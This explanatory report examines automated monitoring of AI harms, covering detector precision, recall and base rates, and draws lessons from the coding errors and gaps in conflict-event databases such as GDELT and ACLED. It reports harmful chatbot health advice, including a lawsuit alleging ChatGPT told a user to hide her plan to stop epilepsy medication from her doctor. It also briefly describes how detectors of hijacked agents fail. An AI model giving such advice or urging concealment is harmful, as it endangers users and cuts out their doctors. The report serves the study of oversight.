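# Automated monitoring of deployed AI systems for emerging harms, and what it misses

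## What automated harm monitoring is and how it is scored

Automated harm monitoring uses software to scan news, user posts, complaints or usage logs for signs that AI systems are hurting people or being misused. It covers misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm or break its rules of use, and deployment harm, which arises from a system in use whether or not anyone intended it. AI companies test their models before release, and monitoring is meant to catch what those tests miss. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a paper on spotting psychological risk in chatbot conversations, points out that such tests are finite by design and cannot anticipate everything that a changing population of real users will bring out.

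Automated monitoring has not yet produced good counts of harms. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found many documented cases of AI being used for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes among its research priorities measuring how often AI-made sexual abuse imagery occurs and monitoring chatbots in use for signs that a user is vulnerable.

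### Where a case can drop out

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In one, a parent asked about an infant who had been exposed to active tuberculosis, and ChatGPT advised against screening, contrary to medical guidelines. An AI judge rated roughly one in five of the 15,555 health conversations as high-risk. The judge scored the advice, and nobody followed up with the patients, so it is unknown whether a doctor screened the infant anyway. Even if no doctor did and the child fell ill, several things would have to go right before a monitor registered the case.

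Harm from a chatbot's wrong answer can go unnoticed. A parent has little reason to suspect a fluent answer, and a doctor who sees the sick child months later has little reason to ask about a chatbot. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of English-language chatbot conversations, found that failure rates have fallen over the last few years but the remaining failures still tend to be invisible.

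Automated monitoring also misses harms that leave no text or log. ChatGPT conversations pass through OpenAI's servers, but anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without its maker seeing the use. Where internet access is poor, these may be the models people use. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models and one large commercial model on matched questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and Hausa, a language spoken by tens of millions of people in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. On a scale from −1 (actively harmful) to 2 (correct), the small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while the large model averaged 2.00 and 1.75. The test covered only 128 answers, and the two raters at first agreed poorly on which were harmful, though both rated the small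 models far below the large one. If the pattern holds, some of the worst advice comes from models whose conversations no company logs.

Even when a written account of a harm exists, a monitor can find it only if it covers the source where the account appears. A complaint written in Hausa to a relative or a local clinic is not in any news feed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that starts from news articles. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that these articles probably show only a subset of what happens.

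Then a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, has to recognise the case. This is hard because the same words can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used an AI judge to score 5,657 conversations twice, once in isolation and once with a profile of what the user had disclosed in earlier conversations. About one in four of the conversations that looked low-risk in isolation became high-risk with the profile. In one, ChatGPT recommended heavy compound exercises to a user with a history of surgery on the small intestine. The judge rated the answer 6 out of 7 for safety without the profile and 1 with it.

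If newspapers pick up the story, the monitor must merge the duplicate reports. It can merge too few and count one event several times, which is called event inflation, or merge too many and count two sick infants in different towns as one case. The system must then raise an alert, which depends on the threshold its operators set, and a person must read the alert and act on it, which depends on how many other alerts are waiting.

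Public-health agencies think about disease reporting in much the same way. *Evaluating Behavioral Health Surveillance Systems* explains the share of cases that a system detects by the likelihood that a case comes to an institution's attention, that someone there identifies it, and that someone reports it. These likelihoods multiply. Hypothetically, if half of the remaining cases pass each of seven steps (noticing, leaving a trace, being in a source that the monitor reads, classification, merging, alert, action), 1 in 128 leads to action. A perfect classifier would improve that only to 1 in 64.

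The cases that survive are not a random sample either. גואטה (2026), in *אל תספרי לרופא* ("Don't Tell the Doctor"), reported on the death of a 31-year-old software engineer from Seattle who, according to her parents, had followed a ChatGPT plan for coming off her epilepsy medicine. Their lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the chatbot told her to hide the plan from her doctor and to continue it through seizures. OpenAI responded that newer versions are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention. The case reached an Israeli news site because the family sued in the United States. A family without a lawyer, or without access to the conversation, would have found it much harder to get such a case recorded anywhere.

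### Inside and outside the company

A public incident monitor is a database of AI incidents that people outside the AI companies build from news or submitted reports. Provider-side monitoring is an AI company's automated inspection of how customers use its models. Public monitors tend to lack usage data, and provider-side monitoring tends to lack the information in news and submitted reports.

A poisoning case from 2025 shows how evidence of harm can be split between a chat log and a hospital chart. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* describes a 60-year-old who changed his diet after consulting ChatGPT, took sodium bromide that he had bought online, and arrived in an emergency department three months later with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors could trace his symptoms to the bromide, but The Jerusalem Post quoted them as saying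 that they had no access to the log and would never know with certainty what the chatbot had told him. Anyone reading the log would have seen a question about diet but not the hospital chart.

Better detectors inside the company would still not show whether users are harmed. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* states that its detectors describe patterns in the AI's behaviour, and that separate studies following people over time would be needed to find out which patterns predict harm to users. Data donation solves only part of the problem. It let Roy Chowdhury and Garimella work without any company's permission, because users exported their own histories, but their sample consists of crowdworkers willing to share those histories for pay, and it contains no health outcomes.

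### AI incidents and AI hazards

What a monitor should count depends on whether harm has to have happened. The most widely usable definitions come from the OECD, where Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, separate actual from potential harm. An **AI incident** is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of at least one of these kinds:

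- injury or other damage to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An **AI hazard** is an event in which an AI system "could plausibly lead" to such harm, so near misses count as hazards. Misuse counts as use, so a fraud carried out with a voice-cloning tool is an incident even if the tool worked as designed. A death makes an incident serious.

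Under these definitions, the tuberculosis advice was a hazard when ChatGPT gave it and became an incident only if it harmed the infant. A company scanning its logs will mostly find hazards, while a newspaper will mostly report incidents, often with the causal link in dispute, as in the epilepsy lawsuit. Adding or comparing the two counts therefore gives very little useful information.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

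Four quantities describe how well a detector does.

- **Recall** is the share of real cases that it flags. Epidemiologists call it sensitivity.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are real cases. Epidemiologists call it predictive value positive.
- The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless items that it flags.
- The **base rate** is how common real cases are among everything that it scans.

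People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of flags that are false. They can differ enormously, and the base rate is the reason. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the relation, with $p$ for the base rate, $R$ for recall and $F$ for the false-positive rate:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{p \cdot R}{p \cdot R + (1-p) \cdot F}$$

A hypothetical chatbot company handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would look excellent on most test sets.

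| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | about 100,000 | about 99.9 million | 99,999,000 |

The detector raises about 101,000 flags a day and 950 of them are right, a precision of 0.94%. Better recall would barely help, since a detector that caught all 1,000 harmful conversations would still have a precision of about 1%. Lowering the false-positive rate would help much more. To reach 50% precision, the detector could wrongly flag only 950 conversations a day, or about 1 harmless conversation in 105,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. Overall accuracy, the share of all conversations sorted correctly, is useless here because a program that never flags anything would score 99.999%.

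The same arithmetic applies to real detectors at much higher base rates. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested programs that look for AI agents under an attacker's control. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it ranked a random attack above a random harmless case about 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of cases, it still raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If they made up 0.1%, only 0.4% of its alerts would be true. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) describes a program that searches the web for text in a rare language. It could find 9,900 of the 10,000 documents that exist, but with a false-positive rate of 0.01% across 100 billion documents, it would also return 10 million wrong ones.

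One obvious remedy is to run the flagged cases through a second detector. In the invented example, a second detector with the same error rates would cut the flags to about 900 true and 100 false, a precision of 90%, if its errors were independent of the first detector's. That assumption is optimistic, because in the study of hijacked agents, three different detectors all made more errors on hard negatives, the harmless cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. For the detector above, precision at the same 2% base rate was 11.7% when all the harmless cases were easy and 3.9% when all of them were hard. A precision figure reported without the base rate and the kind of harmless cases used is therefore little help in predicting how the detector will perform elsewhere.

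A benchmark's ranking of detection tools still holds when the cases they look for are rarer than in the test, because recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on how common those cases are. The tools' precision, however, falls as cases become rarer. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that spot fabricated citations, found that about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be false if 2% of citations were fabricated.

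Recall is harder to establish than precision, the other main score. To check precision, someone reads the flagged items. In the ChatGPT health study, one of the two researchers read 128 conversations flagged as high-risk and could name a concrete failure in each. The researchers acknowledge that this check does not cover risky answers that their judge passed as safe. Measuring recall means finding cases the monitor missed, which requires either a large random sample of unflagged material or an independent source to compare against.

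### Three different tasks

"Monitoring" can refer to at least three different tasks, and a system that does one well can do another badly. The CDC, the US public-health agency, lists detecting cases, estimating the size of a problem and detecting trends as separate uses in its guidelines for evaluating disease surveillance. *Evaluation of CDC's Hemophilia Surveillance Program* notes that "sensitivity" also has two senses, the share of cases that a system detects and its ability to detect changes over time.

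Precision and recall measure how well a system *detects single cases*. The aim is to reach a particular infant or ban a particular fraudster, so every miss matters and every false flag wastes someone's time.

*Measuring trends* does not require catching every case. A monitor that finds only 5% of harms can show that they have doubled, as long as its error rates stay stable. It also needs a denominator. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) frames one such question as a count: among conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in how many per year does the AI encourage those thoughts or fail to discourage them? It found no public source with complete data on either the total number of these conversations or the number in which the AI responds this way.

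Statisticians can correct a flagged share for known errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which in the notation above is

$$\text{estimated base rate} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - F}{R - F}$$

The formula gives the correct rate for the invented chatbot company, 1 in 100,000, but when harm is rare, a small change in the false-positive rate can badly distort the estimate. If real harm doubled, daily flags would rise by less than 1%. If harm stayed flat but the false-positive rate rose from 0.10% to 0.11%, perhaps because users had started asking about a new film, flags would rise by about 10%. A company still using the old error rate would then conclude that harm had grown more than elevenfold. Correction is also impossible when an automated judge flags nothing, as happened in one batch of conversations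 with AI transaction agents described in *Catching One in Five* (2026). Without independent human checks, such a result puts no upper limit on the true rate.

*Noticing a kind of harm that nobody has named* is different again, because recall can't be measured until someone has defined what counts as a case. A classifier trained to find self-harm and weapons questions has no category for a man replacing his table salt with bromide. The task requires grouping unsorted material and looking for clusters that don't fit existing categories. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) does this with social media posts, using a language model to build categories of harm from users' own words instead of starting from an official list. False alarms waste less time here, since a researcher can discard a bad cluster in minutes, but the method can find only harms that people complain about in public.

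Researchers have measured for years how well software does these tasks on news about armed conflict and, in ESG (environmental, social and governance) screening, on news about company misconduct. Both kinds of system turn reports into event records, which list who did what to whom, where and when, so their errors are a fair guide to the errors to expect from news-based monitors of AI harms. The comparison is weakest at the first step, noticing the harm, because wars are hard to hide but a chatbot conversation is private, and the user, its only witness, may not realize the answer was wrong.

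## How conflict databases turn news into event records

In automated conflict databases, each event record also carries a score for how hostile the act was. Knoema's *GDELT Event Database*, a data vendor's page on one of these databases, gives an example that begins "The United States criticized Russia yesterday for deploying its troops in Crimea" and goes on to mention a clash there that injured ten civilians. The software turns this one sentence into three event records, presumably for the criticism, the deployment and the clash. The first would look roughly like this:

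| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | United States |
| Action | criticize or denounce (code 111) |
| Target | Russia |
| Place | Crimea |
| Date | the day before publication |
| Intensity | −2 |

The location is doubtful, since whoever criticised Russia was probably not in Crimea. The action code comes from CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations), a list of more than 300 kinds of cooperation and conflict. The intensity score comes from the Goldstein scale, which runs from −10 for the most severe conflict to +10 for the closest cooperation. The score depends only on the type of action, so a riot of fifty people gets the same score as a riot of five thousand.

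The older programs do all this by matching patterns. Schrodt (2015), in *Event data in forecasting models*, compares them to an immune system: dictionaries hold templates for sentences about events, and a sentence that fits a template produces a record. One such system had a dictionary of more than 100,000 political actors. But matching makes mistakes that no human reader would. Hong, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Research on the Development and Application of the GDELT Event Database*, found that the sentence "Trump arrived in Cleveland aboard Air Force One" had been recorded as a visit to Cleveland by the Air Force.

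### The main databases

GDELT (Global Database of Events, Language and Tone) is the biggest of the automated databases described here. It publishes new records every 15 minutes, about 63 million a year by Hong and colleagues' count, and nobody reviews them. ICEWS (Integrated Crisis Early Warning System) began as a forecasting project of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The archive entry for its monthly totals, Lautenschlager, Shellman and Ward's *ICEWS Event Aggregations*, now carries a notice that they are no longer supported. POLECAT, which the *POLECAT Documentation* describes as the successor to ICEWS, replaced the dictionaries with machine learning and CAMEO with a newer event list, and drew on more than a thousand sources in seven languages. It stopped receiving updates in 2024, according to *GENOME*, an announcement by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), so GDELT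 is the only one of the three still running.

Two large databases rely on researchers instead, and both are still active. In June 2026, ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data) commented on new abductions in its *Is Nigeria's mass kidnapping crisis spreading?* (2026). The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden has released version 26.1 of its event dataset.

According to Schrodt, human and machine coding now differ mainly in how they handle multiple reports of the same incident, rather than in how well they read a single sentence. A human coder collects the reports, discards the dubious ones and writes one record. A program codes every report separately, so someone else has to work out which ones describe the same incident.

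### Misread words and places

ACLED's researchers collected most of the examples in the next two paragraphs, and they had a reason to look for bad ones. The examples show what can go wrong but not how often.

In June 2019, ICEWS recorded a war of words between the United States and Iran as 25 events in Washington in which the two countries fought "with artillery and tanks", all with an intensity of −10. GDELT classified an article about India's protection of cows as conventional military force. Its records of attacks with "aerial weapons" in the United States in 2019 include a high-wind warning and a story about sexual misconduct on crowded flights.

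In a more complicated error, ICEWS coded a surname as a place. It recorded an abduction involving Air Zimbabwe in Chikore on 24 October 2018, but Zimbabwe has no place by that name. Simba Chikore was the airline's former chief operating officer and the son-in-law of the country's former president Robert Mugabe. The news that day was that a court had granted him bail on kidnapping charges, and the program recorded the accusation as an event.

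Vague locations create a different kind of false record. If a report gives the location only as "Nigeria", or names a village that the software does not recognise, GDELT places the event at the centre of the country. In Yemen, this made a largely uninhabited area look like a centre of the war. A blank field would be less harmful, because the default coordinate looks as precise as a real one.

### One abduction, 151 records

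GDELT checks for duplicate reports of an event only within the 15 minutes in which the event first appears. Newspapers keep updating a story for days, so GDELT can record later updates as new events. ICEWS dropped repeats with the same publisher, headline and date, but kept copies of the same agency story from different newspapers. Event inflation is therefore worst for the deadliest events, because more outlets cover them and update their stories whenever the death toll changes.

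FiveThirtyEight, a US data-journalism site, ran into this problem in May 2014. On 14 April, the armed group Boko Haram had abducted schoolgirls from Chibok in north-eastern Nigeria, 276 of them according to most later reports. FiveThirtyEight's Mona Chalabi extracted every Nigerian kidnapping recorded in GDELT, 25,247 in all. The Dish's *An Effort To Eradicate Education, Ctd* (2014) quotes the article's central claim, that kidnappings had risen from 2 in 1983 to 3,608 in 2013. Chalabi considered whether better reporting and more online news could explain the increase, but judged it too large. GDELT's own blog praised the analysis in *FiveThirtyEight Explores Nigerian Kidnapping Trends Using GDELT* (2014).

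The daily figures should have been a warning. OpenNews' *GDELT and the Problem of Decontextualized Data* points out that the article gave 151 kidnappings for 14 April alone, but these were 151 reports of the Chibok abduction.

On 13 May, FiveThirtyEight published a second article, with an animated map of kidnappings across Nigeria. Erin Simpson, a social scientist who had worked closely with GDELT's users, objected on Twitter that the site was counting news stories and that their number had grown exponentially. FiveThirtyEight then added a long correction, which Salon's *FiveThirtyEight issues brutally honest correction* (2014) reproduces. The editors accepted that GDELT holds media reports, not separate events, and that they should have adjusted for the growth in reporting before showing a trend. They admitted that the map exaggerated kidnappings in the middle of the country because GDELT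 puts reports without a location there. They also thought that the duplicate filter had missed conflicting accounts of Chibok, and that these explained at least some of the latest rise.

Adjusting for the growth in news doesn't remove the effect of media attention. Chalabi had tried this adjustment in an update to the first article, dividing the kidnapping records by all of GDELT's records for the same day. OpenNews argued that the result reflects the attention of the international media far more than it reflects kidnapping. The share of news devoted to Nigerian kidnappings can double because more foreign reporters have arrived. Charts of AI incidents based on news have the same weakness.

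Adding sources can also make the record less accurate. Suppose that a program codes any one report correctly with probability $c$, and that $n$ outlets report an incident. In a simplified version of Schrodt's formulas, which treats the errors as independent,

$$P(\text{at least one correct record}) = 1-(1-c)^n$$

$$\text{expected number of wrong records} = n(1-c)$$

Schrodt gives a precision of about 80% for the program behind ICEWS. At that rate, one report of an event has an 80% chance of producing a correct record, and the expected number of wrong records is 0.2. Five reports of the same event raise the chance of at least one correct record to 99.97%, but they also produce one wrong record on average. Twenty reports produce four wrong records on average and barely raise the chance of a correct one. A common filter keeps only one record a day for each combination of actor, target and action.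 It would merge the sixteen correct records into one, but the four wrong ones might all differ and survive, which would reduce precision to 20%.

Human coding avoids most of this duplication, but human coders miss many events. Demarest and Langer (2019), in *How Events Enter (or Not) Data Sets*, describe a project on United Nations peacekeeping reports in which only 18% to 41% of the relevant events were found by both of two independent coders. In two projects on European protests, the overlap was about 60% and 70%. Researchers usually score automated coders against human ones, so some of the apparent errors in those tests may be events that the humans missed.

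### Two checks of GDELT that disagree

Students at Columbia University's journalism school compared 100 randomly chosen GDELT records about Syria with the original articles, as reported in the GDELT Project's *Columbia Journalism School Studies Media Coverage of Syrian Conflict Using GDELT*. The first actor was right in 94.7% of cases, the second in 80.0% and the action code in 77.6%. The first actor's location was right in 84.2% of cases and the second's in 72.6%.

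Hong and colleagues got much worse results from a larger sample. Three researchers checked 400 records each, all from 2021. Among records from English-language articles, 56% had the right action and 55% had the right participants. For other languages, both figures were 53%. The researchers were lenient, accepting incomplete entries as correct.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because the Columbia students marked each actor separately, while Hong and colleagues report a single figure for the participants. If errors in the two actor fields were independent, both would be right in about 76% of the Syrian records. That leaves 20 points unexplained, and the action code shows a similar gap. Chance cannot account for a gap this large, because a score of 77.6% on about 100 records has a margin of error of roughly 8 points.

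The most likely explanation is the subject matter. Reports on the Syrian war are full of the armies, rebels and shelling that the dictionaries were built to recognise, whereas a random sample of all news also contains lawsuits, election debates and presidential planes. If this explanation is right, the Columbia result is a reasonable guide to how GDELT codes wars but a poor guide to how a similar program would code reports about chatbots.

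Both checks only compared the record with the article, so a record could pass even if the article was wrong or planted, or if GDELT already held the same event twenty times. Hong and colleagues measured duplicates separately and found that 1.37 million of 6.64 million US records from 48 days in 2021 (20.6%) were duplicates. They counted records as duplicates if the participants, action and place matched and the records fell within 24 hours of each other. This rule misses a duplicate if the software codes the same shooting as an assault in one article and a fight in the next. It also counts two separate protests in the same city on the same day as duplicates. The true share of duplicates could therefore be higher or lower.

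### Definitions decide the count

Databases can differ enormously even when researchers code the events. For Mexico in 2021, ACLED recorded 6,739 civilian deaths and UCDP recorded 28.

UCDP recorded 18,812 deaths in Mexico that year, more than twice ACLED's total of about 8,300, but it put almost none of them under "one-sided violence", its category for attacks on civilians. UCDP generally requires a known perpetrator. ACLED accepts attacks by unnamed armed groups, and these groups were responsible for more than 95% of the attacks on civilians that it recorded in Mexico. Someone who compared only the civilian figures could therefore wrongly conclude that UCDP had missed the drug cartels' violence.

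For the Philippines in 2020, ACLED recorded more than 1,496 deaths, at least 901 of them civilians, while UCDP recorded 374, including 37 civilians. Much of the difference comes from killings in the government's "war on drugs", often by vigilantes with links to the police. UCDP did not count killings by these vigilantes, who were not trying to take over the government.

UCDP's event dataset also requires at least one death per event, and at least 25 deaths in a year between the same two opponents. Such rules are meant to make the data consistent. A fixed definition makes different years comparable, and a strict one leaves less to each coder's judgement. But requiring a death excludes much of the violence, since more than half of the 93,700 violent events that ACLED recorded in 2021 killed nobody. Demarest and Langer add that strict definitions can make coding less consistent, because vague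 news reports often lack the details needed to apply them.

Most of the criticism of UCDP's rules comes from a competitor, ACLED. ACLED's founder, Clionadh Raleigh, and two colleagues published a comparison of conflict datasets, and Öberg and Yilmaz (2025) re-examined the same cases in *Measurement issues in conflict event data*. Öberg and Yilmaz concluded that thresholds and sources explain little of the difference between the datasets. They attribute most of it to secondary coding rules, different standards for judging sources and misrepresentation of UCDP's data. Magnus Öberg directs UCDP, so he is a competitor too. But Öberg (2025) raises an objection in *Measurement Sophistry* that is hard to dismiss. He argues that Raleigh and colleagues used ACLED as the standard for judging the other datasets, with no independent record of what had happened.

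Monitors of AI harm have to make similar choices. For example, they must decide how much evidence of causation to require before counting a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot as an AI incident. Two careful teams with different rules could reach very different totals from the same articles.

### Do language models fix the coding?

A capable language model would probably not make the crudest of these errors, such as confusing a war of words with artillery fire or a president's plane with a branch of the military. It is harder to tell apart events that look alike, such as a battle between armed groups and an attack on civilians.

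Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, gave six models 1,000 ACLED events each from Nigeria and Cameroon, dated 2020 to 2024. Half involved state forces. The models had to sort each event into one of ACLED's six categories: battles, violence against civilians, explosions, protests, riots and strategic developments. Four of the models were general-purpose. The other two, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, had extra training on 81,104 African events from ACLED.

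| Model | Accuracy, Cameroon | Accuracy, Nigeria | Battles labelled as attacks on civilians (Cameroon, of 339) | Attacks on civilians labelled as battles (Cameroon, of 362) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.8% | 65.4% | 62 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.8% | 78.5% | 35 | 0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 66.2% | 76.0% | 14 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.9% | 79.3% | 16 | 6 |
| AfroConfliBERT | 94.3% | 97.2% | 2 | 1 |
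| AfroConfliLLAMA | 96.4% | 97.0% | 1 | 3 |

The direction of the errors matters as much as their number, because random mistakes between two categories of similar size would roughly cancel out in the totals. Gemma's mistakes all went one way, so a monitor built on it would report too many attacks on civilians and too few battles. Adding solved examples to the prompt did not reliably help. OLMo mislabelled 11 of the Cameroonian battles with three examples and 38 with five.

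Muki and Owolabi also inserted loaded phrases into the event descriptions. Their most striking result was in Cameroon, where "violating human rights" changed the label in four of the six cases. The Nigerian results are more reliable because each phrase was tested 114 times. There, "unprovoked" changed 21.1% of labels and "using excessive force" changed 19.3%, compared with 4.4% for neutral insertions. The same two phrases had no clear effect in Cameroon. AfroConfliBERT's labels never changed in Cameroon, and no type of wording changed more than 7.9% of them in Nigeria. Without training like AfroConfliBERT's, a monitor's count could depend partly on which side's press release a journalist had copied.

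Muki and Owolabi seem to overstate the pro-state bias of the two specially trained models. They call it strong because, in Nigeria, the models were about 31 percentage points less likely to label an event as violence against civilians when state forces were involved. But AfroConfliBERT made only 28 errors on 1,000 Nigerian events. With 500 events in each group, those errors could shift the gap by at most 5.6 points, so most of it must already be in ACLED's labels. A better measure of bias is how much less often a model recognises real attacks on civilians when the state is responsible. In Nigeria, that difference was 22.5 points for Mistral, 6.6 for AfroConfliLLAMA and 4.0 for AfroConfliBERT, though the last could be due to chance.

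The experiment was also easier than real monitoring. The models read ACLED's own notes, in which a researcher had already picked out one event, removed the duplicates and summarised what happened. The two best models had been trained on notes from the same database, so some of their lead may come from familiarity with ACLED's style. The experiment does not show that they can do as well on raw news.

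All four general-purpose models are small, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and far weaker than the best models of 2026. An earlier comparison, in which a specialised conflict model called ConfliBERT beat three general ones, also included no model larger than 14 billion parameters. For stronger models, Muki and Owolabi cite work on related tasks, in which ChatGPT labelled political texts 25 percentage points more accurately than crowdworkers and GPT-4 outperformed experts at political identification. Neither result shows how well a large model separates battles from attacks on civilians. HCSS has already built GENOME, a new event dataset that uses large language models to fill the gap left by POLECAT.

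Better coding would reduce event inflation but not end it. At 98% accuracy, twenty reports of one incident would produce 0.4 wrong records on average instead of four. The program would still have to match the remaining reports to the same incident, even when they give different death tolls and name different villages. Someone would also have to decide whether to count a man shot by unidentified gunmen in Mexico as a civilian.

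## Which places and languages conflict monitors miss

Even a perfect coding program can record only events reported in the sources it reads. For *Expanding the Coverage of Conflict Event Datasets*, Shaver, Kazis-Taylor and colleagues (2023) interviewed journalists who had covered unrest for major outlets. The journalists said they learned of much more violence than they published. Attacks that killed nobody rarely made the news, and Western victims got more attention than others. One reporter said that in the Iraq war, ten dead Iraqis were not worth a story in the New York Times, especially if they had died somewhere remote. In Burkina Faso, attacks that killed six or ten soldiers became so common that they no longer made international headlines.

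Other events never reach a journalist. A reporter who worked with Shaver and colleagues said that most political violence was happening in remote rural areas, where the victims did not even report it. Another blamed the lack of coverage of Pakistan's Balochistan province on its remoteness, strict army control and poor communications. Governments can also cut off reports by shutting down the internet during protests, as Iran's probably did in 2022.

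Danger to journalists can keep an event out of a conflict database even when the press reports it. Reporters in Mexico often avoid naming the gang behind a killing because doing so could get them killed. UCDP may then exclude the death because it requires a known perpetrator.

### Articles per recorded event

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, measured how unevenly the news covers conflicts in 22 countries between January 2020 and February 2026. The measure, called the attention ratio, divides GDELT's articles by ACLED's events:

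$$\text{attention ratio} = \frac{\text{average number of GDELT articles per month}}{\text{average number of ACLED events per month}}$$

| Country | Articles per recorded event |
|---|---|
| Myanmar | 0.29 |
| South Sudan | 1.02 |
| Ukraine | 4.21 |
| Lebanon | 6.51 |
| Iran | 12.12 |
| Belarus | 15.34 |
| Israel | 63.9 |

Ukraine had the most articles of any country, about 1.1 million, but it also had the most events, 266,664, so its ratio of articles to events is moderate. Nemkova reports a 224-fold gap between Myanmar and Israel.

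That figure depends heavily on Israel. Without Israel, the highest ratio Nemkova gives is for Belarus, at 53 times Myanmar's. But Belarus, which Nemkova included as a control along with Poland, had almost no conflict, and dividing by a number close to zero makes any country look over-covered. In a narrower comparison, Nemkova says Myanmar and South Sudan get 15 to 220 times less attention than Ukraine, Lebanon and Iran. This range seems to be a mistake, since the ratios in the table give 4 to 42.

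Israel's ratio may be inflated too, because Nemkova counts Palestine separately. If GDELT assigns an article about the war in Gaza to Israel, the article raises Israel's ratio even though the fighting is counted under Palestine.

Nemkova acknowledges that ACLED misses events, but argues that this makes the estimates conservative, because ACLED misses more in places with little media access. Myanmar may be an exception. Shaver and colleagues searched news agencies' photos and videos for protests and riots, and found that ACLED had recorded about 85% of those from Myanmar but only 37% of those from South Africa. If ACLED's coverage of Myanmar is unusually thorough, the higher count of recorded events makes the country look more neglected than others where ACLED misses more.

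The article counts are also flawed. Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories*, extracted 379,747 protest events in six European countries from GDELT and found that its event table lists only the first article for each event. A separate table held another 982,000 mentions, so the event table contained at most 28% of the links. Nemkova appears to have counted links in the event table, which would leave out most repeat coverage of a famous war, so the true gap could be larger than 224-fold. But human coders could confirm only 448 of 1,000 randomly chosen protest events, so many of the articles in such a count are probably about something else.

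Nemkova also describes the ratio as a measure of English-language coverage, on the grounds that GDELT indexes mainly English-language news. Hoffmann and colleagues quote GDELT's description of itself as monitoring news in over 100 languages and translating 98.4% of the material in real time. Both descriptions could be partly right, since GDELT could translate nearly everything it collects and still collect very little in Burmese. But the articles behind its European protest records included more than 68,000 non-English texts, so its counts are not based only on English-language news. To measure an English-language gap, Nemkova would have had to separate the articles by language.

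Myanmar plausibly gets much less coverage per event than Ukraine, but the exact size of the gap means little. The average number of articles per event also doesn't show how many events go unreported. An average of four could mean four articles about every attack, or forty about one attack in ten and none about the rest.

### Comparing news with other records

The databases miss many events even in Israel, the country with the highest attention ratio. Shaver and colleagues compiled records of attacks in Israel and the Palestinian territories between 2000 and March 2023, excluding military operations. Three existing databases together contained 4,516 of these attacks. Shaver and colleagues found another 4,191 by searching a Hebrew news site and lists kept by advocacy groups, researchers and government bodies.

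The three databases therefore had about 52% of all the attacks found, and the true share is probably lower because some attacks will be missing from every list. They had 72% of the fatal attacks and 50% of the nonfatal ones. They included almost every shooting but almost no stone-throwing. Their coverage was better inside Israel than in the West Bank, where there were about four times as many attacks, and better for attacks by Palestinians than for attacks by Israelis. Anyone using these databases to compare violence by the two sides would get a distorted answer.

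Weidmann (2015), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, compared international news reports with a US military dataset containing almost all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. News outlets were more likely to report attacks in areas with mobile phone coverage. This bias should mostly affect small attacks, since very deadly ones should make the news with or without a phone signal.

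In *The higher the better?*, an earlier study of Afghanistan, Weidmann (2013) compared ACLED with leaked US military records for 2008 and 2009. To make the two comparable, he kept only deadly clashes between insurgents and government or coalition troops, which left 2,568 events in ACLED and 3,559 in the military records. He then checked whether the two sources recorded violence in the same places at the same times.

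| Unit of comparison | Correlation | Share of violent units in the military records that ACLED also marked as violent |
|---|---|---|
| Province and month | 0.68 | 85% |
| District and week | 0.29 | about 27% |
| 20 km square and three days | 0.15 | about 13% |

The last two percentages are not in the paper but follow from its correlations and the share of units that each source marked as violent. ACLED was good at showing which provinces were violent in a given month, but bad at showing which districts were violent in a given week. Imprecise locations could explain some of the mismatch for the small squares, but they are a weaker explanation for districts because news reports usually name the district.

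The military records were also incomplete, so neither source can be treated as the truth. By the same calculation, the military records showed no deadly clash in about 60% of the district-weeks that ACLED marked as violent.

Such gaps can change research conclusions. In *News Media Reporting Patterns and our Biased Understanding of Global Unrest*, Shaver (2022) compared news-based datasets with administrative records from Afghanistan, Iraq, the Philippines, South Africa and Syria. The chance that the news-based data missed an event depended on the weapon, target and perpetrator, as well as on how deadly it was. Shaver also repeated analyses from leading economics and political science journals using news-based data instead of the original records, and could not reproduce most of the published results.

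### Whose newspapers, and in which language

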